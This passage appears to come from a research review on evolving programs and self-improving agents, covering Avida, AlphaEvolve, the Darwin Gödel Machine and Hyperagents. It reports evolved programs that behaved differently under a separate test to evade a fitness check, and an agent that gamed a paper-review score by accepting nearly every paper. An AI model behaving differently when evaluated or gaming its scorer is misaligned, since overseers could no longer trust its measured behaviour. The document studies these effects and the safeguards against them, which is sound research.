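They counted species, meaning groups of closely related programs separated from other groups by many mutational steps. The number of species was highest at intermediate inflows and fell at both extremes. No population ended with more than six. Chow (2005), in *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, compared the species that had evolved together, and the number of pairs available for comparison gives a sense of the pattern:

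| Inflow of each resource (units per update) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coexisting species | 4 | 17 | 111 | 90 | 97 | 35 | 4 |

Pairs exaggerate the differences, since two species make one pair and six make fifteen, but the peak is clear.

When resources flow in at an intermediate rate, a program that can use a neglected resource has little competition for it and multiplies. As its descendants become common, they deplete the resource and lose their advantage, so no species takes over. When resources are abundant, rare programs have no such advantage. Programs that perform only the simplest functions get all the energy they need, and the fastest copier among them displaces the rest. When resources are very scarce, performing a logic function uses more energy than it provides, so programs live on the basic energy that everyone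 receives.

Moderate scarcity increased the range of functions the populations performed, as well as the number of species. According to Chow, populations at intermediate inflows used all or nearly all of the nine resources, whereas those with unlimited resources used fewer.

Other models also show that limiting resources can raise diversity, but their results differ under severe scarcity. *Transition to diversification by competition for multiple resources in catalytic reaction networks* (2015) simulates competing cells and finds that the population shifts from one dominant type to several coexisting ones as resources fall. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* (2014) also finds close to one type when resources are plentiful and more when they are scarce, but, unlike in Avida, diversity does not decline at the lowest resource levels. In the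 2014 model, specialists persist only if being good at using one resource makes an organism worse at using others, a trade-off that experimenters cannot adjust in Avida. The point at which scarcity starts to reduce diversity probably depends on such details, including whether programs still have basic energy when resources run short.

These experiments limited the supply of each reward but kept the number of population slots fixed, so they don't show what happens when a developer shrinks the whole population. They suggest that the design of a limit matters as much as its size. If all variants draw on one shared pool, the fastest copier can take most of it, but if each task has its own limited reward, a variant gains by doing what others neglect. Neither kind of limit guarantees lasting novelty. In Chow and colleagues' runs, the number of species rose and then levelled off, with new species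 sometimes driving out old ones.

### Testing mutants before they can spread

Random replacement is the simplest way to make room, but an experimenter can also examine each mutant and decide whether to keep it. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, described an early version of this in *Digital Evolution* (2003), a feature in PLoS Biology. His group tested every new mutation before it entered the population, then allowed or blocked it based on its effect on fitness.

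In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) blocked harmful mutations in some Avida populations. The unrestricted populations ended up fitter, because some harmful mutations had combined with later ones to produce improvements that the restricted populations could not reach.

In the closely studied population of the EQU experiment, EQU appeared one step after a mutation that destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by roughly half. Only two programs carried that mutation without EQU. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first program that performed EQU, it could no longer do so. A rule that removed every mutant less fit than its parent would have removed both programs. A looser rule could spare such mutants, but Covert has written that nobody can predict which harmful mutations will turn out to be useful.

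*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, studied how programs evolve to withstand high mutation rates. He wanted to stop the programs from also evolving to copy themselves faster, which would confuse the results. He set Avida to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and remove it if it was faster than its parent.

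Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, whereas inputs in the main environment varied. Some mutants stopped copying when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test, returned to the population and copied themselves faster than their parents. The system removed fast copiers that behaved normally during the test and kept those that happened to stall, so stalling spread without any program needing to understand that it was being tested.

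Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment's. This removed the clue, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that made them faster. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking no faster than its parent in the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task afterward.

Repeating the test would have helped less than one might expect. If results were independent, such a mutant would pass ten tests in a row about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10). That is rare for any one mutant, but a population of thousands constantly produces new ones. The system also tested programs only when they mutated, so exact copies of a mutant that passed could multiply without being tested again.

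Ofria finally succeeded by measuring programs in the environment where they were evolving. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Programs could no longer behave differently in a separate test, and any that copied slowly enough to escape removal had gained no speed.

This is a single anecdote, without a count of how many runs went the same way, but Cicala and colleagues saw a milder version in their polynomial system. They made a program less likely to interact the more steps it used during its test, but did not count steps during interactions. One of the processor's registers, a small storage slot, always held zero during interactions, while during the test it held the input, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check that register and stop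 early only when it was nonzero, which saved steps during the test and still let them run their copying code during interactions. This happened more often as the penalty for using steps increased.

Ofria's first rule required only a short extra run for each mutant. But any mutant that the test wrongly passed could leave descendants, so the rule selected for mutants that passed when they should have failed. Generating more variants makes this problem worse. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove in a simplified model that if an evaluator selects for the wrong goal, more variants only make the population reach that goal sooner. Ofria's final rule required continuous measurement and a record of each program's ancestry. Both were easy to obtain in Avida because the software can read every program's history and count every instruction it executes.

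## AlphaEvolve and its forerunners: central copying and culling

Ofria had to monitor copying speed because Avida's programs copied themselves. Developers who want a better neural network or a faster algorithm can avoid most of that monitoring by having their own program do all the copying and removing. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind did this with neural networks years before LLMs could write useful code.

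### Copying strong networks over weak ones

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. How well it learns depends on its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Engineers usually choose these settings in advance, after many trial runs. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) instead used a population of networks to find them in a single run.

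Population-based training runs a few dozen networks in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, and compares their performance at intervals. In one version, the program replaces the weights and hyperparameters of each network in the bottom 20% with those of a network drawn at random from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 and resumes training. Every copy overwrites an existing network, so the population never grows.

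The program that trains each network looks up the others' scores and does the copying itself, without a central process. For the purposes of control, this is still central copying, because the developer wrote the rule and the networks can't alter it. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, later put the same steps under a single controller and used it to train WaveNet, a model that synthesises human speech.

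Jaderberg and colleagues compared Population Based Training with random search, which trains the same number of networks with random hyperparameters and never copies any. It raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level in a set of 3D environments, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on six small StarCraft II tasks. The gain was smaller in English-to-German translation, where the baseline was already heavily tuned. The test score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

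In the 3D environments, copying both weights and hyperparameters worked better than copying either alone. The researchers also varied the population size on the Atari games, a comparison missing from Tierra's record. Populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic and often poorer results, 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains, and larger populations brought diminishing further gains. The larger populations also used more computing, so the comparison isn't equal, but it suggests that capping population size does little harm to performance unless the cap is very low.

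### Removing the oldest instead of the worst

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved the architecture of image classifiers, meaning the arrangement of operations inside the network. Their program keeps a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random and picks the most accurate as the parent. It copies the parent's architecture with one detail changed, trains the new network and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest network, however accurate, a method they called aging evolution. The more common rule removes the least accurate of the networks drawn.

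The researchers compared the two rules in five combinations of image collection and search space. Removing the oldest gave significantly higher accuracy in all but one, which was a set of extremely short runs. In the two combinations with larger search spaces, every run that removed the oldest beat every run that removed the worst.

Real and colleagues suggest that discarding good networks helps because training is noisy, and a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck. The network with the highest score becomes a parent whenever it is among the 25 drawn, which happens in about 22% of cycles (1 − 0.99^25). If the program removes networks by age, this one lasts 100 cycles and has about 22 offspring. If the program removes the worst, the lucky network can stay until something scores higher. In a run of 20,000 cycles, it could have more than 4,000 offspring. With removal by age, an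 architecture can last only if offspring inherit it, and the program trains each of them afresh, so the architecture has to score well repeatedly.

To test this idea, the researchers built a toy problem in which noisy scoring was the only difficulty. The two rules did about equally well on easy versions, and removal by age did better as the problem grew. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that the same thing happens in real networks.

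Removal is also less final here than in nature. A removed network can no longer become a parent, but the program keeps a record of every network it has trained. At the end it gives the developer the most accurate one, even if it removed that network from the population long before.

The team also compared aging evolution with random search and with reinforcement learning, in which a separate network learns to propose architectures from the scores of earlier proposals. Each method had five runs of 20,000 networks, and each run used 450 graphics processors for about a week. Evolution found accurate networks sooner than reinforcement learning, but the two ended with about the same accuracy, both ahead of random search. The best evolved architecture, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on the ImageNet dataset when enlarged, a record at the time. At a similar size, it scored 82.8%, compared with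 82.7% for the best architecture from reinforcement learning, so evolution's advantage was mainly speed.

The evolved networks also needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning, although this wasn't a goal. Real and colleagues suspect the reason is that many machines trained networks at once, so a network that trained quickly joined the population sooner and could become a parent sooner. They didn't test this explanation, but if they are right, a form of selection for fast reproduction can arise even when the developer's program does all the copying. Here it did no harm, since faster networks are useful. A developer could prevent it by waiting for every network in a generation to finish training, but machines that finished early would then sit idle.

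### Wiping out most of the population

Culling can be much harsher than this and still help. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, evolved controllers for two simulated robots, one that drove through a maze and one that walked on two legs. They divided the ground into squares and assigned each robot to the square where it ended its trial. Each square was a niche that could hold a limited number of robots. At intervals, the program kept the robots in five randomly chosen occupied niches and removed all the others.

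A lineage is more likely to survive an extinction if it occupies many niches. If it holds 1% of them, it has about a 5% chance of holding at least one of the five spared niches, and if it holds 10%, the chance is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Extinctions therefore favour lineages whose offspring behave in many different ways and spread quickly into empty niches. Lehman and Miikkulainen estimated this ability by making 200 mutants of a robot and counting how many niches the mutants reached. It rose significantly higher with extinctions than without, in both tasks and on all four schedules they tried.

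With extinctions every 600 generations, the robots also performed better on both tasks. Populations without extinctions did not significantly outperform those with them on any schedule. The best walker came from a population with extinctions every 300 generations and went almost twice as far as the best one from the populations without extinctions. The researchers concede that the interval may need tuning, which would require a developer to run extra trials. Still, the result complicates the finding from Avida that selection pushes evolving mutation rates too low. The robots' mutation rates were also free to evolve, and a culling rule that favors varied offspring may counteract that pressure.

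### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The initial program can be very crude. A controller then repeats four steps.

1. The program database selects a parent and several other programs as inspiration. It stores earlier programs with their scores and keeps some subpopulations apart, so that one early success doesn't take over everywhere. It also preserves good programs of different kinds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, gives length and complexity as examples of how programs may differ.
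2. The prompt sampler combines these programs and their scores with instructions and any background the user provides, such as equations or research papers.
3. An LLM proposes edits, usually replacements for particular passages. The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones. The controller applies the edits to a copy of the parent.
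4. Evaluators run the new program, often on easy tests first so that failures cost little. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines. Promising programs go into the database.

The evolving programs cannot copy themselves or change how the database selects parents. But one part of the reproduction code, the instructions in the prompts, can change. An LLM can also suggest new instructions, which evolve in a separate database alongside the programs.

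### What central copying has achieved

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and for 56 years nobody had found a general method for complex numbers that needed fewer and could also serve as a building block for larger matrices. The reduction compounds for larger matrices, because they can be repeatedly split into blocks that the same method can multiply. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five levels of splitting, the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications ((48/49)^5 ≈ 0.90).

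Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Google also used some of the programs that AlphaEvolve produced. One, a short formula for assigning jobs to machines, recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources across the company's data centres. Another made an important operation in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve thus sped up the training of the models that write its edits, although people still decided what to deploy.

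Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists many further uses. The system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also changed a neural network for planning electricity flows so that it found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. The quantum circuits it suggested had a tenth of the error of earlier ones. Google now regularly uses it to design its own AI chips. Laurynas Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced its general release to cloud customers in 2026. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a better bound on how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote the optimisation program behind that bound, and each version took about five hours to test.

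The Japanese company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which also leaves all copying to the developer's program. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report that it beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square after testing only 150 programs. It also designed a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions with a small LLM, and the procedure worked with other LLMs too. On ten programming contests, it started from another system's good solutions, improved scores by only about 2.3% and mostly stayed close to the code it was given. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's code.

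### How much the choice of parents matters

AlphaEvolve's developers tested what selection contributes by removing it. In their "no evolution" version, which gave the LLM the same starting program every time, performance was clearly worse on two tasks, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. Freezing the prompt instructions, which are one kind of reproduction code, also lowered performance on matrix multiplication. This loss was small and was measured on that single task, with three runs per setting.

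Lange and colleagues compared three rules for choosing parents. Always using the starting program did worst. Always using the best program so far improved quickly and then stalled. The most successful rule gave each program a weight

*w* = *s* × 1/(1 + *N*),

where *s* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score relative to the median, and *N* is the number of offspring it already has. A program far above the median (*s* close to 1) with nine offspring has a weight of about 0.1. A program exactly at the median (*s* = 0.5) with none has a weight of 0.5, so it is five times as likely to become the next parent. The rule takes account of scores without letting the best program do all the reproducing.

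These results seem to conflict with those of Gideoni and colleagues, whose simple method ignored scores when it chose earlier programs and often did as well as ShinkaEvolve. The baseline probably explains the difference. Always returning to the starting program discards every improvement found so far, while the simple method built on earlier working programs. Much of the gain in both ablations may therefore come from building on earlier work, and less from ranking it.

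Lange and colleagues found that culling before evaluation also improved results substantially. Their system, ShinkaEvolve, measures how similar each proposed program is to those already in its subpopulation and rejects near-duplicates before evaluating them. An extra check, in which an LLM judged whether a similar program was really different, added little. They also fixed the size of the archive but did not report how results changed with it.

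### Needing a score is a separate cost

All these successes came from problems where a program could test the answer. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement rules out tasks that need manual experiments, and Lange and colleagues limit ShinkaEvolve to problems with well-defined numerical objectives. Even when a program can score the answers, writing it can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions.

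Some of this cost is falling. AlphaEvolve can use an LLM to grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity. Formal verification, in which software checks a proof step by step, also extends what a computer can judge. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that use formal verification to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research. But neither method can determine which goal is worth pursuing.

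It would be a mistake to count the work of writing a score as a cost of central copying. Google's cloud service separates the two in practice. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the models, the program database and the prompt sampler, while the customer is responsible for the evaluator. The earlier systems also show that either can exist without the other:

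| | Task score affects which variants spread | No task score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's program copies | AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, Population Based Training | Lehman and Miikkulainen's robots |
| Variants copy themselves | Avida with rewards for logic functions | Tierra |

The robots belong in the right-hand column because the program did not choose parents by how far they walked or whether they solved the maze. Selection came from limited room in each niche and random extinctions, and good walkers still evolved. If AlphaEvolve's programs could copy themselves, its users would still have to write an evaluator, because otherwise nothing would favour useful programs over those that were good at copying themselves.

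Such users probably lose little by copying programs centrally, because they want copying to follow the score anyway. Suppose a developer has enough computing time for 1,000 evaluations of 100 hours each. If programs copied themselves and a fast copier with no better score came to fill half the population, about 50,000 of the 100,000 hours would go to testing its descendants. If copying speed happened to match the score exactly, the hours would go to the right programs, but the developer would still gain nothing over central copying, and each program would also have to carry working copying code.

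Nobody has run AlphaEvolve with self-copying programs, so this argument is untested. The closest direct comparison is an experiment by Cicala and colleagues, in which central copying solved more of the hard tasks but by less varied routes. That variety could matter when a program's current score is a poor predictor of whether it will lead to something better. A developer can allow for this while keeping control of copying, as ShinkaEvolve does by favouring programs with few offspring. The rule for admitting programs to the archive needs similar care, because a strict one can discard the ancestors of later improvements, as happened with agents that edit their own code.

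## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: freezing or opening the reproduction code

AlphaEvolve freezes nearly all its reproduction code, so the programs it evolves can't change it. Other researchers have let that code evolve while still scoring every variant themselves, so their results show more directly what developers lose by freezing it. The idea of letting reproduction code evolve is about twenty years older than LLMs that can write useful code.

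### Programs that write their own offspring

The computer scientist Lee Spector has worked since about 2001 on autoconstructive evolution, in which each program writes its own offspring and the method it uses can change from parent to child. *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language* (Spector and Robinson, 2002) describes two systems that evolve programs in Push, a language designed for the purpose. PushGP produces offspring with standard operators, such as random mutation, which the developer writes and the programs cannot edit. In Pushpop, code inside the evolving programs produces the offspring.

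A Pushpop population has to learn to reproduce before it can improve at anything else. In an early test where programs had to find a formula that fitted a set of data, most populations soon learned to reproduce and then began to improve, according to a passage quoted in *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms using Linear Genetic Programming* (2021).

Autoconstruction did less well on harder problems. In slides for a talk at MIT, Spector (2017) looked back on 15 years of work and called autoconstruction "harder and less successful" than ordinary evolution of programs, though perhaps with greater potential. He still hoped it would produce better evolutionary systems than people can write.

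By then his group had a version, AutoDoG, that could solve at least some hard problems. Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, attribute its success to three components: a simpler way of storing programs as linear genomes, a rule for choosing parents that maintains diversity, and constraints that force offspring to vary. The last two are controls the developers imposed from outside. If offspring were not required to vary, a program could copy itself exactly, as Hintze's tiny language models did.

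In slides for another talk, Spector (2017) compared the two approaches on a programming problem that involved several data types and a loop. PushGP, with its fixed operators, solved it in up to about 95% of runs, and the 2016 version of AutoDoG in 5–10%. Spector also said in the slides that autoconstruction could now succeed as often and as fast as evolution with fixed operators. The evidence that the programs had discovered better ways to vary was weaker. In 2016 it consisted of data from single successful runs, which Spector and colleagues called anecdotal.

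For most of this history, freezing the variation code improved results. Random changes to the code that writes offspring usually break it, which ends the lineage. An LLM's edits are more likely to work, which may be why later systems had more success.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues test each rewrite instead. Their first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The agents can rewrite their tools, prompts and working methods, but not the LLM that powers them, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most experiments.

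A run lasts 80 iterations and produces one new agent in each. The control program chooses parents by a rule like the one ShinkaEvolve later used, which favours high scores and few offspring. Here the score enters the rule as

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))),

where *α* is the share of test tasks the agent solved. Only offspring that can still edit code count against a parent. For an agent that solved half the tasks, *s* is 0.5, and for one that solved a fifth it is about 0.047, so if both have equally many offspring, the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to become the next parent.

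Testing happens in stages to save money. Each new agent first attempts ten tasks, and only agents that can still edit code attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python software, agents that solve over 40% and rank among the top two attempt another 140.

Even in the standard version, the meta agent is partly frozen, so the agents control only part of their own variation. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's test logs and writes the instruction for the next change, following a prompt that no agent can edit. The parent then carries out the instruction.

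In 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves an editing tool that could view selected lines and replace particular passages. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have an LLM pick the best attempt. These are ordinary engineering changes that a human programmer could have written.

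### What freezing cost in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time. The Polyglot scores here come from fewer tasks than the figures above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Meta agent frozen as the starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
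| No archive; parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the meta agent frozen, the system gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. The frozen system's scores rose early and then levelled off. In three runs of the full system on Polyglot, scores had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap on that benchmark is probably not just luck. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the frozen version.

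The two versions also did not use the same amount of computing. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 with the frozen meta agent. Much of the extra money probably went on testing, because 51% of the full system's agents could still edit code and so qualified for the longer tests, compared with 33% of the frozen version's. For $22,000, a developer could have run the frozen version twice and kept the better result, or run it for longer. A longer run might not have closed the gap, since the frozen version's scores had levelled off. Still, the 11 points are best read as an upper estimate of the performance lost by freezing the meta agent when spending is equal.

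Always choosing the best agent as the parent lowered performance about as much as freezing the meta agent did. This shows that a developer who freezes the parent selection rule needs to choose a good one. It isn't evidence against freezing the rule, because developers wrote every selection rule in the table and the agents couldn't edit any of them.

The history of the best SWE-bench agent shows why the greedy rule did badly. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule that admitted only improvements would have discarded both, but the control program kept them because they still worked, and their descendants eventually beat every earlier agent.

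### What Hyperagents opens and what it keeps fixed

The fixed instruction prompt suits coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. Learning to write better poetry wouldn't help an agent in this way. To make self-improvement work in other fields, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the task and the meta agent that changes it into a single program. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code.

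A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and how it organises calls to the LLM, in both halves of the program. It cannot change the LLM, the test tasks, the scoring program, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule that selects parents. That rule is almost the same as before, but its midpoint is now the average score of the three best agents instead of a fixed 50%.

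The safeguards around the experiment also stay fixed. Agent-written code runs in closed containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computing. The agents can install common software packages only from a local mirror. They never see the final test tasks, so they can't learn the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that agents could still find ways to exploit the training score. The researchers log and publish every prompt, tool call and code change.

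### Editable and frozen meta agents compared

The main experiment used two tasks outside software repair. In paper review, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly produces a robot that stands tall and still, which scores 0.348, lower than jumping.

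Each version ran five times for 100 iterations. The table gives the median final test score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent frozen as first written | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with its coding instructions | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
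| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The misleading starting score of 0.0 makes freezing the first meta agent seem ruinous in paper review. The starting agent scored zero because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers, not because it judged papers badly. One of the evolved agents later accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent could make about two-thirds of the gain from 0.0 to 0.710 without judging the papers. A programmer could probably have fixed the format quickly.

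Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also made the frozen meta agent crude on purpose, to leave room for improvement. Its entire instruction was one line, to modify any part of the code. Their result shows that freezing a crude meta agent hurts performance, but a developer who intended to freeze it would presumably write a better one first.

The customised version gives some idea of what better engineering can achieve. The researchers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instruction step for the new tasks, and its median score rose from 0.0 to 0.590 in paper review and from 0.0 to 0.348 in robot reward design. The fully editable version scored higher on both, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only the instruction step was frozen, and the coding agent that carried out the instructions kept evolving, so these scores do not show how well a completely frozen meta agent would do.

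With only five runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the two versions are equally good. The team compared paired results with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs, the exact p-value can fall below the usual 0.05 only if the same version does better in every pair (1/2^5 ≈ 0.03, one-sided), so one exception is enough to keep a real difference from reaching significance. The versions also differed visibly in behaviour, with the editable one nearly always producing reward functions that made the robot jump and the customised one often producing ones that only made it stand tall.

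In coding, opening the whole meta agent brought no clear benefit. Hyperagents raised the score on the Polyglot subset from 14% to 34%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 38% from the same starting point. On the full benchmark, hyperagents gained about 18 points and the older system about 16. These results would make sense if the older system's instruction prompt, which people had written for coding, already worked well.

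None of these comparisons controls for computing effort. The researchers measured runs in iterations, and within each iteration an evolved agent could make any number of LLM calls until its time ran out. If editable meta agents learned to make more calls, some of their lead would come from extra computing. The researchers estimate that a run on the two tasks used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), 33 million of them for making the changes.

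### Evolving a meta agent and then freezing it

A developer can also let the meta agent evolve for a while and then freeze it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this for another purpose, to test whether better ways of improving carry over to a new task. They took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a program that grades solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems.

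The median gain was 0.0 starting from the original meta agent and 0.630 with a frozen meta agent from the earlier runs. To find out which half of the program was responsible, the team transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately. The meta agent alone gave a gain of 0.620, and the task agent alone gave 0.100. The starting score was again zero because of the output format, so these gains include learning to answer in the right format.

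Letting the transferred meta agents keep evolving added little. Their median score was 0.640 after 200 iterations, compared with 0.630 for frozen ones after 50. The experiments differed in length and each had only five runs, but they suggest that developers can block most changes to a meta agent once it performs well. Developers could then inspect one fixed version instead of a new one in every iteration.

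The evolved meta agents built tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory for recording lessons. One memory entry noted that a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers and cut its accuracy to 52%, and a later entry proposed explicit criteria for rejection. Another addition flagged reviewers that gave nearly the same answer every time. People can read and understand such code, and could copy the useful parts into a frozen meta agent.

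### Letting agents choose the parents

In a smaller experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also opened the other part of the reproduction code, the parent selection rule. The newest agent in the archive could rewrite this rule and then choose the parents. The experimenters no longer had full control over selection, although their program still supplied the scores. They started these agents with random selection and compared them with agents that kept it throughout and agents that used the hand-designed rule.

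| Parent selection | Median score, averaged over both tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-designed and fixed | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In every run, the agents replaced random choice within a few iterations by a version of a well-known method called the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score,

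bonus = *c* × √(ln(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)),

where *N* is the total number of offspring so far, *n* is the number that this agent has produced, and *c* sets how much exploration counts. An agent with no offspring gets a bonus about three times as large as one with nine (√10 ≈ 3.2). The hand-designed rule also favours neglected agents in this way, so the agents had largely rediscovered what people already knew.

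The agents then kept adding to their rules, including rewards for diversity and recency and a mechanism that increased exploration when progress slowed. The researchers suspect that this complexity made the rules oversensitive. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had to find a good rule from scratch while the fixed version began with one. Letting agents edit the hand-designed rule would better test whether freezing it holds them back.

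Freezing selection seems to sacrifice less performance than freezing variation. A short, known selection rule did at least as well as anything the agents invented, so freezing it caused no measurable loss. Freezing the crude initial meta agent gave up a large gain, at least outside coding. Customised instructions recovered much of that gain, but someone had to write them for each new kind of task, so this safeguard also takes human time.

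### Hyperagents against other recipes

The experiments so far all come from teams that Zhang led. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check. It compares Hyperagents with three other recipes for evolving agents, all using the same LLM, GPT-5.4. The starting agent was either MiniSWE, whose source code the recipes could edit, or Codex, where they could change only prompts, skills and other outer layers. The tasks came from a simulated bank's customer service and from a coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. Each final agent attempted every task eight times.

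The table shows how much each recipe changed the average success rate, in percentage points. AGE is a fifth recipe that the team designed after studying the other four.

| Recipe | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Coding, MiniSWE | Coding, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| AHE | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| GEPA | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 |
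| AGE | +6.6 | +7.9 | +5.9 | +3.5 |

Of the original four, the team describes only Hyperagents as letting agents edit the procedure that modifies them. Hyperagents beat A-Evolve and GEPA in every setting except coding with MiniSWE, but AHE did about equally well overall. AGE, whose rules for selecting, diagnosing, changing and admitting agents stay fixed throughout a run, beat Hyperagents in every setting. Progress on these tasks therefore does not require an editable meta agent if people put enough work into a fixed procedure.

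AGE had some advantages, though. Its designers had already studied how the other recipes failed on the same benchmarks, and its searches cost about 25% more than those of Hyperagents, which was the cheapest recipe in every setting. The recipes also differ in many ways besides whether the meta agent can change, so this comparison, unlike an ablation, cannot isolate the effect of freezing it.

The average success rate can also rise while an agent stops solving some tasks. In banking with MiniSWE, Hyperagents raised the success rate by 5.2 points. Its final agent solved 13 tasks that the starting agent had never solved in eight attempts, but no longer solved 10 that the starting agent had. In coding with Codex, the average rose even though the final agent gained two tasks and lost five. A developer who looked only at the average would miss these losses, whether or not the reproduction code was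 frozen.

The study also gives reason to doubt the usual selection rules. Wang and colleagues took the final agents of the four recipes in each setting and had each produce three offspring by the same process. They checked whether existing selection rules would have picked the parent whose offspring improved most. Random choice would pick that parent 25% of the time. The rules picked it in more than 55% of cases in coding, but in only 17.5% and 8.8% in the two banking settings. The agent with the highest score did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four settings.

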